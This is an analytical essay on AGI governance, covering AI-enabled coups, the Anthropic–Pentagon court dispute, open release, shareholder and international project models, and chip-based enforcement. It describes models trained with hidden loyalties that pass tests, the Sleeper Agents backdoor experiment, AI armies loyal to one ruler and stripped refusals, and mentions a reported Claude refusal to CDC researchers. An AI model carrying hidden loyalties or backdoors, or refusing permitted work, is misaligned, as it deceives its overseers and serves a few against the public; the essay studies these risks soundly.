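*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), argues that advanced AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate can now check those in power. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people and used a large network of informers to watch a population of about 16 million. An AGI that read everyone's messages might need only a data centre and a small technical staff. Most governments also depend on taxes from ordinary people's work. If AI did most of that work, a government could tax data-centre owners instead, and a general strike would hurt it much less.

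AGI does intellectual work, so a ruler would still depend on soldiers and police until machines could do their jobs too. That dependence would limit the ruler's power, but Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so plotters might not have to replace a whole army.

### Three routes to a coup

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. How easy each one is depends partly on who develops the AI.

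| Route | State project | Leading company | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems loyal to one leader | Easiest, because the leader can put them into the army and police | Harder, because the company has no army | Easier for any ruler with enough chips |
| Hidden loyalties | Easy, because few outsiders can test the model | Easy for insiders, though customers and officials can run tests | Harder if the training data and code are public too |
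| Exclusive access to the best systems | Easiest, because officials can classify the model | Possible until the company sells the model or a rival catches up | Hardest |

In the first route, a leader fills the army, police or civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. Davidson and colleagues worry most about heads of state, who could order the armed forces to adopt such systems and justify the rush by pointing to competition with a foreign rival. A chief executive could do something similar inside a company. OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023 largely because nearly all his staff took his side. A chief executive with a loyal AI workforce wouldn't need the support of human staff, though unlike a head of state he would have no armed forces.

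If an AGI were released openly, any government with enough chips could download it and train it to stop refusing orders and be loyal to the ruler, even if the country could never have built one itself. Power would then be spread more evenly between countries but more concentrated inside some of them.

The second route is harder to notice. Someone trains a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person or group. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them, and the army could end up using those systems. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI projects have the best opportunity to do this. A state would therefore be vulnerable to insiders whether it bought all its military AI from one company or built it in a state project.

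*Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some experimental evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers planted a simple trigger, so the experiment doesn't prove that anyone could plant something as complicated as loyalty to a person, but it does suggest that ordinary testing might miss such a loyalty. Publishing the model's weights helps only a little, since nobody can detect a loyalty by inspecting them. Publishing the training data as well would give outsiders a chance to find the examples that taught it.

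In the third route, a few people keep a much stronger AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design new weapons. A state project makes this easiest because officials can restrict access on national security grounds without raising much suspicion. Companies also hold back strong models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. When rivals are a few months behind, the lead is probably too small to let anyone overthrow a government. But if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically, a lead of a few months could mean a far larger gap in capability.

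The remedies Davidson and colleagues propose include training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems. Giving several groups access is hard to combine with the secrecy a state project would need to prevent theft.

All three routes assume AI far more capable than today's, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. The argument is strongest where it relies least on superintelligence. For example, a ruler who replaced disobedient soldiers with obedient machines would only need machines that could do the soldiers' work well enough.

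### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or for killing enemies in war, two jobs that have traditionally needed many people's cooperation. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reconstructs the dispute from emails, sworn statements and internal government memos.

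The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance while those limits were in force. But the limits were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude or shut down a model after handing it over.

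In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. For example, American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements from data brokers. An official could read only a few of these records, but an AI system could combine them into a profile of almost everyone.

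On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

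Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

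The Pentagon set out its reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and had become hostile in the press. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

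### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Rules the measures illegal |
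| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

Anthropic's win in the US District Court for the Northern District of California was nearly complete. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The first law covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. She also found that no law allowed Hegseth to order contractors to boycott the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

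The judges in Washington were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, two of the three judges worried that nobody can fully predict what Claude will do, while the third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

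The same two judges formed the majority in September. They had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the second law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the two rulings are compatible because the judges read only the first law as requiring a bad motive. Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required one.

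Lin's account seems to weaken part of the evidence for the September ruling. The majority relied on a case in which Claude refused to answer an agency's researchers. Lin explains that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for government, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority's broader point is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train restrictions into its models and the Pentagon can't be sure it has found them all.

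The Pentagon can currently remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still use it, and so can contractors in their work for other customers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

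### A check on the state, or a veto over it?

On one view, Anthropic acted like the South Korean commanders when it refused to help with something it thought dangerous. Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported its request for a rehearing. They warned that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", and that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist them for it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

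The opposing view is that nobody elected Amodei, and he should not decide how the country defends itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical military AI keeping control over lawful uses of it. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, but his concern isn't only partisan. Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, officers in an emergency might have had to wait for an executive's permission. Another company could use the same kind of control to obstruct a war that most voters supported.

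The facts fit the first view better. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and OpenAI was ready to sell within hours, so the refusal didn't stop the military from doing anything. The government's response went much further than finding a new supplier. According to an unchallenged estimate in Lin's court, the full measures would cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The prospect of such a loss would make most companies hesitate to refuse.

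The second view would be much stronger if only one company had AGI, because that company could block a government's plans by refusing to supply it. If several companies had AGI, the government could look for the one with the fewest objections. Companies can therefore slow a government down, or draw public attention to what it wants, but they probably can't stop it unless they all refuse.

The September ruling also makes one protection against coups harder to rely on. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to refuse unlawful orders to help someone seize power, but a developer that builds in refusals now risks losing military work even if its motives are good. People often dispute what is lawful during a crisis, as they did in Seoul, so the Pentagon could not resolve this problem by replying that it asks only for lawful uses and that a coup isn't one. A model that always accepts its commander's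 view of what is lawful would give no protection against that commander.

Neither alternative would have produced such a dispute. In a state project, the developers would work for the government, so an engineer who objected could resign but couldn't withhold the model. If the weights were public, the Pentagon could download them and train away any refusals without asking the developer's permission.

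### Are governments fitter to hold this power?

The best argument for state control of AGI is that whoever runs the first project to build it could, in effect, end up running the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a scenario in which AGI quickly improves itself into superintelligence. The project might then be able to automate most of the economy, raise its own army and stop anyone else from catching up.

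Forethought argues that companies are a poor choice for that role because nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to handle political power. By default, a company's AGI would obey its chief executive or its board. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. Even if the board stayed in control, it would answer mainly to large shareholders. Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can decide how to cast a majority of its shareholder votes, while more than 150 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. Democracy is the best method people have tried for controlling political power, and governments have a far better claim than companies to exercise that power.

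Forethought also expects the government to step in once a company becomes extremely powerful. If so, the choice may be between a state project whose rules legislators have debated and one that officials improvise during an emergency.

Opponents of government control reply that a state already has soldiers, police, prisons and the power to tax, so it is the last organisation that should also have sole control of AGI. Democracies have worked partly because no leader could use all of these powers without other people's help. In April 1992 Alberto Fujimori, Peru's elected president, closed Congress and suspended the constitution. He succeeded because the army supported him. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he failed partly because some of his commanders held back. A president with a loyal AI army wouldn't have to worry about whether it would obey.

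Forethought's own analysis partly supports this reply. Forethought considers a company the least likely of the possible developers to become a world government, because the company's own state can watch it and take it over by force. No domestic authority could do the same to a state project. Foreign governments could try to restrain one by threatening war or cutting off chip-making equipment, but both are dangerous. So although a company would probably use such power worse than a democratic government would, it is less likely to get it.

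The stronger argument depends on how far ahead the first project gets. If AGI arrives gradually and several developers stay close together, nobody needs to hold supreme power, and it makes sense to keep the army and the AI laboratories under separate control. If one project suddenly leaves the rest behind, that separation may last only until the government decides to end it. Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly, and it doesn't claim that state control is better overall. When it earlier compared one Western project with several, it leaned against centralising, mainly because that would concentrate power.

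### Would public weights spread the power?

Supporters of open release think giving everyone the model is a simpler solution. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that openness keeps power out of the hands of a few companies. Openness also weakens a government's control over users, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded model. By contrast, some federal agencies lost access to Claude on the day of Trump's order in February.

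Publishing the weights would almost completely prevent a small group from gaining power through exclusive access to AGI. Journalists, courts and opposition parties could use the same AGI as the government to check official claims or look for hidden instructions in government software. Other countries could use it to strengthen their defences.

Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) dispute this kind of argument in *Open (For Business)*. They accept that openness lets people inspect, reuse and adapt AI, but deny that it gives them the means to compete with the largest companies. Building a model still takes huge amounts of data, paid labour to prepare that data, and computing power that a few companies own. People who don't own enough chips have to rent them, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The two main software frameworks for building AI models are free, but they were created by Meta (PyTorch)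 and Google (TensorFlow). When outsiders improve such a tool or build on an open model, its owner can use their work in its own products.

Some of their evidence is out of date. Meta was the most prominent company releasing open models in 2023, but Chinese companies now lead the field, so American technology companies have less control over it. The objection about chips has become stronger, though, because the best open models need such expensive equipment.

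People may not need to match the government's computing power to prevent a coup, though. Suppose a government had enough chips to run ten million copies of a public AGI and a group of universities could run a thousand. The universities would lose any contest that depended on the amount of work done, such as designing weapons or flooding the internet with propaganda. But a thousand copies might be enough to examine the software in the army's drones, if the government allowed it, or to warn people about a method of surveillance. Openness is therefore better at exposing an abuse of power than at stopping one by force.

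Even that depends on keeping access to hardware, because a government that wanted to silence its opponents could order cloud companies to stop serving them.

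## Can mixed or international arrangements do better?

Mixed arrangements can probably improve on a purely private, national or open project, but each fixes one weakness and tends to make another worse. Selling shares in AGI companies around the world would spread profits much more widely than it would spread control. Allied governments in a joint project could restrain the United States if they kept control of something it needed. Public money could sustain good open models, though probably not at the frontier. A single project, like a ban on AGI, would require somebody to stop everyone else from building it.

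| Proposal | Owner | Who pays | Who gets the model | Who can halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Mostly private investors | Customers, within the host government's limits | The company or the host government |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies | The same governments and companies | Users in member states | Mainly the US government |
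| Laboratory modelled on CERN | Member states | Their taxpayers | Depends on the treaty | The member states together |
| Consortium modelled on Intelsat | Member states and investors | The same states and investors | Depends on a two-thirds vote | The US by its majority, other founders by kill switch |
| Publicly funded open models | A public body or non-profit | Taxpayers | Everyone | The funder, until release |
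| Antitrust protection for open releases | Companies | Companies | Customers first, everyone later | The company, or a government with the legal power |
| Prohibition | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Every government that takes part |

### Shares for the whole world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under their host government's rules. Anyone in the world could buy shares, and the host government would promise not to seize the company. Bostrom says the present system roughly approximates this model. He wants people to compare it with other plans and doesn't claim to be sure of it.

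The model is meant to avoid three problems. A closely held company answers to very few people, a national project shuts out every other country, and a new international body could take years to set up. Bostrom also hopes that foreign investors would have less reason to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned.

In the fullest version, a single American company would lead. The government could help it with subsidies, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy competitors without antitrust action. Foreign governments and their citizens could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and charities would ideally hold a large block. The US government could still ban an unsafe product, or stop work on stronger models until the company met its standards. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better. A single company could pause without losing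 to a domestic rival, but with several, each would have less power.

He argues that the model gives the world two chances to stop a dangerous project, because both the company and the government must approve it. A state project needs only the government's approval. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly supports him, since Anthropic refused, but OpenAI was ready to take its place. If there were only one company, its refusal would matter more, but it would also depend more heavily on the government's favours.

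### How unequal would ownership be?

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to test the common assumption that a government project would represent the public better than a company. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to almost 1, when one person owns everything.

To calculate the Gini coefficient, we rank the world's population from the smallest owner to the largest and plot the share of the total that the bottom 10%, 20% and so on together hold. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B.

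Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population. Suppose they all had equal stakes in a US national project and nobody else had any. The curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a thin triangle:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

The Gini coefficient is therefore 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. No standard database measures this directly, so he starts from the figure for all wealth, 0.89, and raises it because shares are more concentrated. For example, the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares but only about 35% of its wealth.

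On these figures, share ownership is somewhat less unequal than a US national project. Bostrom expects the real difference between the two to be larger, because many governments would tax the shareholders' gains and spend the money on their citizens.

The same formula gives odd results for other projects, however. The last two rows of this table use approximate current populations.

| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient |
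|---|---|
| All Americans equally | 0.96 |
| The world's shareholders, in proportion to their holdings | 0.90–0.92 |
| All citizens of the US and eight close allies equally | 0.91 |
| All Chinese citizens equally | 0.83 |

A Chinese state project scores as the most equal because China has more people and the formula treats them all as having the same influence. Few people outside China would feel better represented by it. When a project's owners hold equal stakes, the measure depends only on what fraction of humanity they are, not on whether they have any say in what the project does.

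### Do shareholders control the company?

A share can carry a right to profits but hardly any voting power. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If these classes made up 90%, 9% and 1% of the shares, the holders of the last 1% would cast about 85% of the votes. Ideally, he would spread votes as widely as profits, but he also suggests that founders might receive the shares with the most votes.

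Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the real world closer to his model, with the same split. Investors around the world can now buy shares, but the founders keep a majority of the shareholder vote.

Many small investors never vote, because they own shares through funds. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to a democracy, in which people choose representatives to decide for them. But democracies give each citizen one vote, while a saver's influence would be proportional to their money. Much of the world's population owns no shares and would have no vote. Bostrom suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them, which they could do if they had the money and the will.

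Shares would also do little for a rival state's security. If China owned 20% of an American AGI company, it would receive a fifth of the dividends, but the US could still forbid the company from selling China its best model. Bostrom accepts that rivals would probably continue their own projects for now, and claims only that a stake might make them hurry less. Shares therefore seem a fairly good way to divide AGI's profits, but a poor way to divide control of it.

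### Could anything stop the government from taking the company?

Bostrom argues that American property law protects foreign investors better than a treaty would. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, but the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. In 1943 and 1944, Britain and the US agreed to cooperate fully on atomic energy, including after the war. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

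Another of his examples is less helpful to his case. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but the US seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the seizure illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Property law might likewise compensate the owners of an AGI company while leaving the AGI with the government, and money would be a poor substitute if AGI brought as much power as people fear.

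Bostrom also considers physical protection, because legal promises might fail. The company could put data centres and copies of its weights in several countries. Each country could hold a cryptographic key and send regular signals to the data centres, which would shut down unless enough signals arrived. If the US seized the company, a large enough group of countries could stop its machines by withholding their signals.

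Some of these protections would also make the company harder to regulate. The US government could not directly enforce an order to stop training at data centres abroad, and every extra site is another place for thieves to attack. Bostrom wants rich and influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but they might also oppose a long safety pause that cut the value of their investment.

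The US has also moved away from this part of his model. In 2026 the Trump administration talked about taking stakes in AI developers, and the Pentagon tried to stop its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. According to Algon's *Open Global Investment* (2025), Bostrom responds to doubts about American promises by saying that investors still buy US bonds eagerly. But bondholders only have to trust the US to pay its debts, not to leave a decisive military technology in private hands.

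### What the critics say

Algon sorts the objections into three groups: the model won't work, it won't do enough, or it will have bad side effects. The best-known objection of the third kind comes from Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, who objects that the model would protect the investment gains of people who, in his view, made a catastrophe more likely. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to encourage another company to join the race. At its offer price in November 2026, the company was worth about a thousand times as much.

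Bostrom replied that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments should be reluctant to punish them afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on very large gains, such as an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%. His reply addresses the charge of unfairness better than it addresses the worry about incentives. A founder deciding today whether to start another AGI company would still expect a fortune if it succeeded, and would suffer only a small part of the harm if it caused a disaster.

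Another critic wrote that profit can corrupt the people inside a company, as in the tobacco industry, and that insiders could train a superintelligence to favour themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities abuse their positions too, so the critic would need to show that companies are worse. The secret weapons programmes of the twentieth century give his answer some support. But it doesn't make companies any safer, and his model relies on governments to restrain them.

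Critics also pointed out that China offers investors much weaker protection, so a Chinese version might be impossible. Bostrom thinks this makes the model less likely to be adopted there, but no less desirable. Another objection was that the model doesn't stop a misaligned AI from taking over. He replied that every way of developing AGI shares this danger. That is true, but it means most of the safety in his model would have to come from regulations that he leaves for others to design.

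### A partnership of allies

Several governments could instead own the project together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the US, its democratic allies and leading AI and chip companies form a partnership and share its cost. The partnership is meant to be more legitimate than a company and less threatening than a secret American project.

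The partnership's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries pay for different levels of access. The partnership would start with a pilot, in which it would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the US and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, members would pay for a larger cluster every year or two. People in member countries could use the models through an online service, or through licensed operators that held secure copies of the weights.

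Belfield wouldn't ban private developers. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, to the partnership. Others could buy them once the next generation was ready, so companies outside the partnership would always be a generation behind.

He ranks three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best. He leaves out open communities because he doesn't expect them to be able to afford frontier models.

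| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield's rankings are his own judgement, and whether the allied project scores well depends on the allies having real influence. He expects the US to make the decisions after consulting them. Their main protection would be the right to leave, but the computing cluster would be in the US under American guard, so allies who left might lose what they had paid for. They would have more leverage over future models, because the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. That leverage would be weaker if the partnership bought all its chips early.

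The financial argument has also weakened. Belfield expected computing clusters to become too expensive for most companies, and saw cost-sharing as a main attraction. The largest American technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A pilot would have to compete with them for chips and staff, or persuade them to hand over part of a business in which they have already invested heavily. Governments that wanted the partnership would now have to argue for it more on safety and legitimacy than on cost.

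### CERN or Intelsat?

People often call an international AGI project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. European governments founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member state has one vote on its council, and its founding treaty requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work.

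An AGI laboratory on these lines would give small countries a real voice and let outsiders check its research. But Belfield points out that CERN's physics has little military use, so rival countries can work there together without much fear of theft. Bostrom adds that a laboratory with international staff would struggle to keep its models secret until they were safe to release. If it followed CERN's rule and published everything, it would have the dangers of open release as well as the cost of a state project. A CERN for safety research, which wouldn't train frontier models, avoids most of these problems, but it doesn't settle who builds AGI.

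Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests a more commercial precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites. The US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Members invested in it, received a return and paid to use the satellites, while private contractors built the equipment. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing.

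Intelsat's voting rules let the US lead without deciding everything alone. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the US 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5% under the interim agreement. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the US votes, so the US had to win over some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the US share at 40%.

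Intelsat shows that the US will sometimes share control of an important technology that it could build alone. But the US had unusual reasons to share this one. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed ground stations on foreign soil. The US military also had its own satellites, so the US could share the commercial network without sharing its military communications. Commercial and military uses would be much harder to separate with AGI, because a system that could write software for a business could also plan a cyberattack.

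### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the precedent. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, to avoid discouraging China from joining, but it could join later.

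The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would ban frontier training elsewhere. The US would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. The treaty would reserve 10% for countries that followed the rules, whether or not they joined, and the remaining 23% would be sold. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the US would have by itself. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing the values it learns would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

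The allies' veto depends on the rule about founders. Companies could buy some of the 23% but would get no votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only the remaining 77%, the US would have about 68% of the votes, enough to pass a two-thirds test alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same note, includes treaty text whose voting clause requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the allies could lose their veto as companies bought shares.

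Physical safeguards would support the voting rules. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and every founder's leaders would have access to a kill switch. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, so nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. Forethought suspects the US wouldn't accept the kill switches, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

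The original Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members. A reply to worries about the technology spreading, in a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, suggests that an AGI project could share much less and hold its contractors to strict security rules. The reply adds that members with a stake in the project would have less reason to build, and perhaps publish, their own AGI.

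The plan is a better answer to concentrated power than Belfield's, because the allies would keep machines and keys that the US couldn't easily replace. A weakness is that, as with Intelsat, the founders would start with an interim agreement and negotiate a permanent one later, no later than five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could push the American share down because the US still wanted their cooperation. If AGI had made the US far more powerful by the time of the negotiations, it might see no reason to give up anything.

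Forethought has become less sure about an international project. The author still tentatively prefers one to the other feasible options. But Forethought notes in the newsletter version that he now expects a milder acceleration of AI research and thinks ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment, both of which would make a monopoly less necessary. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the organisation doesn't plan to continue most of this work. It also summarises a more modest idea, in which the US would pause frontier development for one month once AI crossed agreed thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month would be very short for that, given that Intelsat's permanent agreement took about four years from the first conference to entry into force.

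### Paying for openness

Tan, Vincent and colleagues want to keep AI open without relying on the generosity of companies. They propose that public institutions fund open models and provide the computers to run them, so that people without expensive chips could use them. This would fix the main weakness of open communities, their lack of compute. Users could also complain to the public body running the service, which could correct faults and answer to a legislature.

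Nobody could recall the published weights, though, so public funding would not reduce the greatest danger of open release. A government could refuse to publish a model that failed its safety tests, but the project would then be a closed state laboratory until the results improved. Matching the leading companies would also take a budget on the scale of the Apollo programme, far more than most public AI projects have. A project that stayed a year or two behind the frontier would cost much less, and it could still give researchers models to study and could train people who might later inspect the leading companies.

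In 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed a different bargain, in which American AI companies would release open models on a schedule in return for protection from antitrust law. The institute wants the US to compete with the Chinese companies that dominate open-weight AI. The American companies would still pay for the research, so the government could get more open models without building its own laboratory.

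The delay is hard to choose because a shorter one would serve the bargain's commercial purpose better but add more risk. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if American companies released their models a year after finishing them, most users would already have something better from China. If they released them after two months, the models would attract users but would also give attackers abilities that no open model had yet offered. Letting an independent tester postpone a release would be safer than fixing the date, but companies would then have a reason to welcome bad test results for models they preferred to keep closed.

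Antitrust protection could also make it easier for companies to agree on a joint safety pause, which they may hesitate to do if they fear a collusion lawsuit. But companies could use broad protection to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. Congress could limit the exemption to safety agreements.

### The case for nobody building it yet

Some people reject all three options because they think AGI would be too dangerous whoever built it. Barnett and Scher want governments to create an "off switch", the technical and legal ability to restrict dangerous AI, and then agree on an international halt. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

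Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the idea to Congress in a 2026 bill. Sanders also wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies. The two aims are compatible, since a state could share in the profits of existing AI while forbidding companies to build more advanced AI. But a fund that paid for health care out of those profits would give politicians a reason to end the ban early.

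One of Bostrom's critics argued for waiting on moral grounds, because they wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of human extinction in return for a wonderful future and thought nobody had the right to take that risk for everyone else. Bostrom replied that people alive now would probably live longer on average if somebody built AGI, even if it was unlikely to be safe. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and AGI would arrive in five years. If it had a 10% chance of letting that person live for 1,000 more years and a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately, the person would have about 105 years left on average.

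The arithmetic is correct, but it counts only people alive today, not the later generations that extinction would prevent. It also treats a small chance of an enormous lifespan as a fair exchange for a probable early death, a gamble most people would probably refuse for themselves. Waiting 20 years for safer AGI is another option, and it might save many more people than would die because of the delay. Bostrom says that his paper doesn't address whether anyone should develop AGI, and that his model would be the wrong one for somebody who wanted to stop it. But he considers successful alignment more likely than a shutdown.

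### Who would stop everyone else?

Both a ban and a plan for a single project need a way to catch people who ignore them. Members of the consortium Forethought proposes would have to police frontier training outside it, and the single company in Bostrom's proposal would need the US to deny licences to its rivals. A law in one country isn't enough, because if the US stopped its own developers and China didn't, the American lead would last only months.

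Chips offer the best means of enforcement, because few companies can make them. Belfield notes that at least six manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. He describes several ways to keep track of chips after their sale:

- An inspector sends a coded message to a chip and times the answer, because a chip that somebody has moved far away takes longer to reply.
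- A limit on how fast chips can exchange data keeps users from joining thousands of them for a large training run.
- A chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permit.
- Several governments must approve a large training run before the chips will start it.

These methods need new hardware, so they would do little about the millions of chips already in data centres. Inspectors could visit the largest sites, which use too much electricity to hide easily, but it would be hard to force a government to admit them. Forethought proposes cutting off a country that refuses from trade in AI. China might consider that a minor loss if it believed the alternative was permanent American dominance.

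Limits on computing power also weaken as methods improve. Forethought would require permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute behind Grok 4. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a run at that limit would achieve what takes 27 times as much compute today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and gradually start monitoring universities and ordinary businesses as well as a few giant companies.

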